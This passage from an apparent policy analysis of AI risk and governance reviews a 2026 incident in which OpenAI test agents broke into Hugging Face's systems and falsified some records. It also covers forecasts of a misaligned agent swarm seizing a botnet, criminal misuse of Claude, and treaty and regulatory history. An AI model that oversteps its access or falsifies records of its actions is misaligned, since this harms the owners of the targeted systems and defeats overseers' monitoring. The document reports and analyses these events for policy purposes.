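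OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident. It also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI already had useful precautions that it wasn't applying to these tests. That is a good argument for requiring companies to monitor the AI they use internally, and a weaker one for slowing all development. Monitoring may not be enough for long, though. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

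Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. The leading commercial models refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A rule that restricted open-weight models without giving defenders an alternative might have slowed the clean-up. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

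The investigation was more independent than a company's own report, but it had limits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. One reader of the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted the law to make companies accept investigations after serious incidents, with the kind of access American investigators have after a plane crash.

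### From 41 servers to the whole internet

Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about what a similar swarm could do 6 to 12 months after his September essay. He thinks a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The increase in capability is the best-supported part of this forecast. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 3-fold in 6 months and 10-fold in 12. By December a newer OpenAI model had also broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. But nobody knows how the length of a software task translates into the number of computers a swarm could seize. The July agents got deep into one company, whereas a lasting botnet would have to enter a vast number of differently built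 systems and survive attempts to remove it. Amodei is describing at least 20 times the damage done by NotPetya, a self-spreading program that crippled companies around the world in 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage by the US government's estimate.

His forecast also assumes that agents will behave as badly as they did in July and that nothing will stop them. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, but nobody yet knows how well this will work or whether every other developer will do the same. The agents' aims also matter, because the July agents were trying to pass a test, and controlling the whole internet would have done little to help them. An agent stuck on a hard problem, however, might well seize more computers to work on it.

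Amodei gives no probability for such an event. If the chance were 3% and the damage $300 billion, the expected loss would be $9 billion. That would easily justify spending a few hundred million dollars on isolation and monitoring that removed most of the risk, but not a pause that cost the economy more than $9 billion, unless the pause also prevented the even larger damage Amodei expects from later models.

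The period he describes, March to September 2027, also limits which responses could help. A law with a two-year lead time, proposed on the day he published, would not take effect until September 2028. If he is right about the timing, the first protection has to come from the companies and from powers that governments already have. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator writing in a personal capacity calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. It could be the last if agents get better at falsifying records, because people would then see fewer warnings.

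### Misuse and the trouble with counting incidents

People have also used AI in cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in that campaign, with people making a handful of important decisions. Claude's output sometimes included login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

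Both cases became known because the attackers used a model whose developer could see what they were doing. A developer can't see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on private machines. Victims may not know what was behind an attack either. When Hugging Face first disclosed the July attack, it suggested that someone might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an unrestricted open-weight one, so a database compiled that week could easily have listed the attack as a crime.

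Counts of AI incidents are a poor measure of risk. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents clearly violating their developers' or users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically. If they do, the count will rise even if agents behave better. To interpret it, people would need to know how many times agents ran without incident, and agree on whether the Hugging Face attack counts as one case or 700.

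Counts are even less informative about catastrophes. None has happened in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. If the monthly chance of a catastrophe was constant, that record rules out only a chance above about 6%, with 95% confidence. In the earlier example with a potential loss of $2 trillion, acting early was worthwhile at a monthly chance of only 0.4%. Ruling that out with the same confidence would take about 62 years without a catastrophe, and most of the evidence would then be about obsolete models.

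Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests estimating the cost of severe AI risks before they happen. The US government already requires insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to organise the same exercise for AI. The prices would depend on the chosen scenarios, but insurers would have to state their assumptions, which others could then challenge.

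### The case that institutions set the pace

Rapid progress in AI research would be less urgent if AI could have large effects only after institutions had changed to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage can move only so fast, so they expect the economic and social transformation to take decades, as it did with electricity. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention, and that such intervention would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

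In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously enough to run tests for it. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They call resilience the most neglected defence, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, whatever safety measures developers take. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years, so they want to know how to make testing faster.

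The evidence on science and jobs mostly supports Kapoor and colleagues. Scientists have more ideas than they can test, most French firms have adopted AI with limited effects so far, and the American employment gap is widening by a few points a year. Their argument also weakens the objection that pacing AI development would delay cures. If laboratories already have many untested hypotheses, getting the next model three months later may barely delay the next cure. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

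Some adoption is fast, however. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. An organisation can start using an AI tool in an afternoon but need years to retrain staff, write procedures and build backup systems, so slow organisational change can delay protection more than it delays the danger.

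A more serious problem for the argument is that an attacker or a runaway agent doesn't have to wait for institutions to adopt AI. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, and no company had reorganised its work to use it. It needed only computers to run on and a vulnerable target. Slow institutions can also help an attacker, because an organisation that takes years to adopt new tools may also take months to install a security patch.

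This reply is convincing about timing, but it doesn't show that resilience is the wrong remedy. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the agents and rebuilt its systems before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. But resilience takes time to build, so anyone relying on it has a strong reason to start before the most capable attackers appear.

### Which harms wait for adoption

The slow-adoption argument therefore works for some harms and fails for others, depending on what has to happen before the harm becomes large.

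| Harm | What has to happen first | When protection has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread job losses | Many employers reorganise work around AI | As adoption spreads, with data to guide the response |
| AI failures in power, water or transport | Operators come to depend on AI | Before they install it in essential systems |
| Cyberattacks by criminals or states | An attacker obtains one capable model | Before such a model is widely available |
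| Loss of control | A developer runs one capable, misaligned system | Before the developer starts testing it |

Suppose a new AI capability appears today, and adoption follows an S-shaped curve from 1% of firms now to 50% in five years. If the government starts work today on a rule that takes two years to put in place, about 6% of firms would have adopted the capability when the rule takes effect. If adoption reached 50% in only three years, 18% would have. In both cases most adoption would still be ahead, so the government could wait to see the first effects before drafting a rule. But some harms need only a single capable system, and the same rule would leave everyone exposed to those for two years. To be ready in time, the government would have had to start two years ago, when there was less evidence.

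Criminals take time to learn new tools, and the NCSC found that none of the AI-assisted attacks reported this autumn exploited a new weakness. Adoption also affects how much damage a single AI system can do, because an attack is worse when hospitals and power grids depend on the computers it reaches. A government could therefore reduce the damage from an attack or a runaway agent by slowing the use of AI in essential services, without slowing the development of frontier models.

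Many proposals would require testing before a model's release. That can work for dangers that arise when customers or criminals get hold of a model, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. To cover that danger, a rule has to apply to models that companies use only internally, and someone outside the company has to be able to check what happens inside it. Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators in each company would allow this if the evaluators could see every model in use and report what they found.

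## Historical cases and studies of treaties

A rule that protects people from a single dangerous AI system has to be in force before anyone runs that system. Past cases give some idea of how quickly governments and scientists can act together, and how often their efforts work. People cite all four cases compared here as models for AI.

### Four cases of collective action

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a general convention that contained no binding cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. As *Accounting for unintended consequences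 of resource policy* recounts, every UN member later ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised both superpowers and led them to work together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and they open their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

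Biologists have restricted risky research without a treaty. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the dangers. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976 and started to relax them in 1978, after the feared harms had not appeared.

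The fastest treaties came after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Soviet news acknowledged the accident. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping those affected.

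| Case | Trigger | Lead time | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Hypothesis in 1974, ozone hole in 1985 | 15 years from the hypothesis, under 4 from the hole | Countries report their production and trade | Worldwide end to CFCs by 2010 |
| NPT | Chinese test in 1964 | About 5½ years | IAEA inspections | Nine nuclear-armed states today; one member has left |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own worries | Pause at once, guidelines in 2 years | Committees at research institutions | No known disaster; rules relaxed from 1978 |
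| Accident conventions | Chernobyl in 1986 | 6 months for the duty to warn | Countries' own reports | Duty to warn, but no safety rules for reactors |

The lead times depended heavily on what the rules required. Warning neighbours about an accident is a light duty for a government, and the diplomats of 1986 could work from guidelines on warnings and assistance that the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985. A treaty on the safe running of reactors came into force only in 1996, ten years after the accident, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Chernobyl therefore shows that governments can agree within months if they have a draft ready and the duties are light, but it is poor evidence that they could agree as fast on a limit to AI development.

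Ratification adds further delay after negotiations end. It took 15½ months for the Montreal Protocol and 20 months for the NPT. If the length of software tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow about 20-fold in 15½ months and almost 50-fold in 20 months. If it doubles every seven months, it would grow about fivefold and sevenfold, respectively.

Berg's pause is the only one of the four that began almost immediately. It covered a small community of scientists who mostly depended on public funding and their peers' good opinion, and almost no biotechnology companies stood to lose money. The 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause was addressed to companies in a commercial race, and they ignored it. The biologists' example is more relevant to norms among AI researchers, such as which experiments to avoid, than to limits on what companies may build.

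Only the accident conventions followed a disaster. A measurement prompted the ozone treaty, a weapons test prompted the NPT, and a few scientists' unease about their own planned experiments prompted the pause on recombinant DNA. Visible, alarming evidence seems to help a great deal, even without a catastrophe.

### What inspections missed

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, although dozens could build them. CSIS notes that no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test.

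Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret. In 1991 coalition forces found evidence of a programme with a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Until then, inspectors had mainly checked that countries used their declared facilities as promised. After the discovery, the agency committed itself to looking for undeclared facilities too, and in 1997 it approved stronger inspection powers, which 133 countries have since accepted. Fixing this known gap took six years, even though the inspection system was already operating. Inspectors still largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

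A treaty can also weaken over time. According to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, the NPT review conference ended in deadlock in May 2026, as it had in 2015 and 2022, each time because of a single regional dispute. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that President Trump declined a Russian offer to keep observing, for another year, the main limits of New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. An AI agreement between the United States and China would likewise need both countries to be willing to renew it.

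### What caution has cost

People who fear hasty rules for AI often point to nuclear power. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate that the slowdown in nuclear plant construction after Chernobyl has caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide since 1986, including 141 million in the United States. Countries burned more fossil fuel instead, and people breathed dirtier air. The estimate is based on satellite measurements of pollution and the locations of plants.

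For comparison, if Chernobyl eventually causes 50,000 cancer deaths, which is towards the high end of most estimates, and each victim loses 20 years, the total loss is one million years of life. Even if the slowdown's true toll were only a tenth of the estimate, it would equal that of more than 30 such accidents.

Makarin and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that the figure "should not be interpreted literally". They could not quantify the accidents that a larger nuclear industry might have had. It is also doubtful that Chernobyl caused the whole slowdown (see Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*). American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, when costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The 141 million years for the United States are therefore the least convincing part of the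 total.

National politics, rather than the treaties of 1986, stopped reactors from being built. In the United States, campaign donations from fossil fuel companies rose after the accident and became associated with votes against nuclear power. Utilities also kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and these were more likely to have accidents. Restricting new AI models could have a similar effect if it left hospitals and banks relying on older models that are easier to fool. That would depend on the rule, because a limit on training the most capable models need not stop companies from fixing those already in use.

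Nuclear plants take many years to build, and regulators who changed the rules during construction made them more expensive. The guidelines on recombinant DNA also changed, but a typical experiment was short and most of the changes made the work easier. AI falls between these cases, because a company can adapt its next model to a new rule within months but commits to a data centre for years. Rules that officials expect to revise often are therefore better applied to models than to data centres.

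The comparison with nuclear power is weakest for the gravest risks. A reactor accident does limited damage, so the estimated deaths from caution can easily exceed the deaths from an accident. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to AI killing most of humanity has to weigh the deaths from caution against roughly 80 million expected deaths.

### How often treaties work

Four famous cases can't show how often treaties succeed, because people remember the successes. The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 study led by Steven Hoffman in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says his team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. The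 team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it could combine studies of outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by team members Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

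Hoffman's team also compared treaty designs. Outside trade and finance, the only feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better, though this evidence is only suggestive. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and the team found no effect when measuring from its entry into force. The process of negotiating and signing may therefore change behaviour more than the legal obligation does.

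That is discouraging for many proposals on AI, which consist largely of reporting and outside scrutiny. It suggests that an international AI agreement needs penalties as well as inspectors. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In a forum post on lessons for AI, Schwab contrasts this with the Paris climate agreement, which a country can leave without penalty. None of this counts against national transparency laws, because a government can fine a company that lies to it.

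The team had already published a protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that listed policy area, enforcement and the number of countries among the things to compare. This lends the study some credibility, because the researchers are less likely to have chosen these comparisons after seeing which ones looked interesting.

There are still good reasons not to conclude from this result that treaties don't work. The Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With four times as much independent data, the same effect has a Z-statistic twice as large. Economists have plentiful records of trade, while researchers who study wars or torture have far fewer records, so trade treaties may look more effective partly because their effects are easier to measure. The 224 studies also cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000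 treaties in existence, and the treaties they cover are not a random sample.

A deeper problem is that countries choose which treaties to join. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and that each has a 10% chance of starting a programme in a given year, whether or not it has signed a treaty. The other 80 have no interest. If 10 of the 20 and 70 of the 80 sign, members start programmes at a rate of 1.25% a year and non-members at a rate of 5%. The treaty seems to cut the rate by three quarters, although by assumption it has no effect.

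Research on the NPT has struggled to separate the treaty's effect from differences between the countries that joined and those that didn't. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies, of which six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed or no results. In the most careful study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, or about 50% and 11% over ten years. But governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it, so the two groups may have differed in ways researchers couldn't observe.

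The same bias can make a treaty look useless. If the countries with the worst pollution are the keenest to sign a treaty against it, members may have dirtier air than non-members even when the treaty helps. A treaty may also still affect what its members do even if most of them were already willing to comply when they joined. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract such countries and also restrain them later, for example after a change of government.

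The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, because governments may accept penalties only when they already intend to keep their promises. If so, adding penalties to an AI treaty would keep some countries out rather than make them comply. Hoffman's results are best read as a warning against assuming that a signed AI treaty would work. They are little help in predicting how well a particular treaty with few members and real penalties would work.

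### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding agreement on many aspects of AI is close to impossible for now. The United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept outsiders examining its companies' model weights and training. Smaller powers want access to AI more than they want rules, and international bodies can't enforce much. Better summits won't change these interests, but a crisis might, by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

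The paper advises governments to prepare for a disaster rather than hope for one, so that they can act before attention moves on. It recommends that they draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, give public AI institutes the authority to respond to an emergency, and set up private channels between rival governments. It argues that what follows a crisis depends on whether people see it as a shared threat, whether someone has the accepted authority to act, whether institutions already exist, and whether the main powers want the same thing.

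Its own cases show that crises do not reliably lead to international governance. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already knew how to work together. They produced tougher international standards for banks and a new body to monitor financial stability. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed, because no institution was responsible for it. COVID-19 caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, yet countries mostly responded separately. The World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began.

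The size of a disaster is a poor guide to how much cooperation follows. An AI crisis would resemble the financial crisis only if it hurt the United States and China together. If AI agents from one country crippled hospitals in the other, the victim might well respond by speeding up its own AI development. The reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl also shows that a frightened public can push governments into choices that kill more people than they save.

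Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, take the opposite view. Both were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. They want an international AI agency that would gather evidence, support common testing standards, share information about risks and help governments to regulate, but would not license every model. They would start with a coalition of willing countries, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, so that the United States and China could not delay it.

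A coalition without the United States and China could gather evidence and train staff, but it could not limit frontier development. By the UN panel's figures, those two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so the coalition could bind at most the remaining tenth. Chesterman and Hall also write that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. They give no figures, and the history of nuclear power suggests that whether prevention is cheaper depends on the guardrail.

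Both positions call for building institutions now, but they differ on whether those institutions can achieve binding limits before a serious AI disaster. Preparation matters in either case. Suppose that after a first serious disaster, there is a 2% chance each month of a worse one until new rules take effect. If governments start from nothing and need 24 months to put rules in place, the chance of a worse disaster is about 38%. If a treaty and inspectors are ready and governments need only six months, the chance is about 11%.

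Wilkinson and colleagues' calculation works only if the first disaster is large enough to move Washington and Beijing but small enough for people to survive and respond, and nobody can count on that. If the first disaster is an irreversible loss of control, it will be too late to agree on limits. This is the best reason to try for binding limits early, even if the attempt will probably fail. Miotti (2026) goes further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, arguing that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

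Past successes give some hope for such attempts. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point out that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. An earlier appeal for global limits on AI, which Üzümcü supported, cited the treaties on ozone and biological weapons, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI*.

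These examples refute the claim that rivals never cooperate on dangerous technology, since the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT together during the Cold War. But they don't show that cooperation is likely to succeed, because one could also list failures, and the example of infectious diseases includes COVID-19. The ban on biological weapons is also an awkward precedent, because it has no inspections and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the ban still mattered, because scientists could not admit to working on such weapons and almost no state claims to have them. That is a real achievement, but a similar ban on AI would offer little protection if one secret project could endanger everyone.

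### Where the analogies fail

Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build nearly all frontier AI outside China. A state that signs an AI treaty therefore has to control companies that know far more about the technology than it does. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. By comparison, Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years. A treaty can still limit what private companies make, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. CFCs had few large producers, just as frontier AI has few developers today, and the largest producer, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986.

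A more important difference is that DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs. Refrigerators went on working with other chemicals, so the world gave up very little. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, some researchers call ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members' interests hardly conflicted. Nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI model. The same model may help to design drugs, repair software and attack a power grid, so limiting its abilities takes away benefits along with dangers. The NPT handled a similar conflict by promising its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could likewise offer access to the best permitted models to countries that accept limits.

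A definition of CFCs from 1974 still worked when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, because the chemicals had not changed. A definition of dangerous AI might be out of date before enough countries had ratified it. To avoid this, an AI treaty could let a technical body adjust its thresholds, much as the Montreal Protocol's members can vote to tighten the cuts on chemicals it already covers. Those votes bind every member without a new round of ratification, and members have used them several times. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted or keep a veto that could block the changes.

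Inspecting AI is harder still. A bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium or uranium (25 kg in the case of uranium), which inspectors can weigh. Frontier AI needs large numbers of chips, which inspectors could count, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Google DeepMind's researchers estimate that this efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a limit on computing power would have to fall by two thirds every year just to hold capability steady. A stolen set of model weights can also be copied onto a hard drive, unlike a missile or a centrifuge.

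Inspectors would therefore have to find ever smaller projects or examine the research itself, which Chatham House's paper says is the kind of access China cannot accept. A limit on computing power is easiest to check while the most capable models still need enormous data centres, so governments that want one have a reason to negotiate early, regardless of how soon a catastrophe might happen. Because checking would become harder, the limit would allow time to develop other protections but would not replace them.

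## The record of AI governance from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, governments and AI companies have produced laws, voluntary pledges, outside inspection schemes and the beginnings of talks between the United States and China. Two useful tests of these efforts are whether a measure was in place before the danger it addresses and whether it changed anyone's behavior.

### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. American states started later and moved faster.

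| Law | First proposed | Takes effect | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU duties on most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
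| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2025 at the earliest | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | At most 24 months |

In his June essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The comparison fits the European Union better than it fits California. By the time the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied, the length of software tasks that AI could complete had grown about 150-fold, assuming it doubled every seven months.

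However, the figure of 12 months slightly understates how long California took. Its legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Counting from the introduction of that bill, California took 23 months and ended up with a weaker law. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they do.

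Under SB 53, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

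The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates others, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's first draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the long negotiations, so in this one respect Europe benefited from moving slowly.

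The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the most powerful group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 needs about a thirteenth of the computing that the same capability required when the act came into force. A model far below the threshold today could therefore match one that was above it in 2024. The Commission can move the threshold without new legislation, so this part of the act can adapt if officials use that power. California's threshold is ten times higher, and the state's technology department can only recommend that the legislature change it.

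The EU postponed its high-risk rules largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. For AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, the duties now start in August 2028. The lead time for regulation therefore has to include the time it takes to write detailed standards.

### What the laws have changed so far

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of AI laws. SB 53 had been in force for six months and the European duties on general-purpose models for eleven. Neither prevented the attack, and it is uncertain how far either applied to it.

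The European act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the attack happened during such a test. California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send summaries to the state's emergency services office. But its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which this attack did not. Deception by a model counts if the model subverts its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that covers agents that falsified some of their records during a hacking test.

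Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped either, because OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had made it public. A requirement to monitor internal tests would have helped more.

There is better evidence that the laws have changed what companies publish. Anthropic issued a framework for complying with SB 53 before the law took effect. Most leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Publication also helps outsiders hold companies to their commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the group had misread ambiguous wording. Before 2026 such a dispute would have been about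 a broken promise rather than a possible breach of the law.

The penalties are small, however. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), which is 30,000 times the maximum fine. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, but it gained that power only in August 2026.

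Evidence about how much regulation hinders AI innovation is thin on both sides. In 2021 the European Commission forecast that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000–7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000–7,500 for verification, adding 5–9% to the price. The Commission was assessing its own rule, and nobody can check the estimate against experience because most of the duties do not yet apply. Companies have held some AI products back from Europe, but they have mostly blamed privacy and competition law. The American laws are unlikely to have cost much, because they exempt small developers from most duties and mainly require documents from large ones. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about what limiting the speed of AI development would cost.

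### Promises without penalties

Voluntary pledges take much less time to put in place than laws. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing and better security for model weights, and nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

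A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Companies can reasonably keep some security measures secret, so the 17% probably understates their real efforts. But collective commitments are meant in large part to reassure rivals, and a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks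 would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, so it was unclear when the most demanding promise made in Seoul would require them to stop.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies using public documents and a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or surpasses people. OpenAI's overall grade rose from a D+ a year earlier, which suggests some improvement, though the institute changed its indicators between editions. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether a C+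 is good enough.

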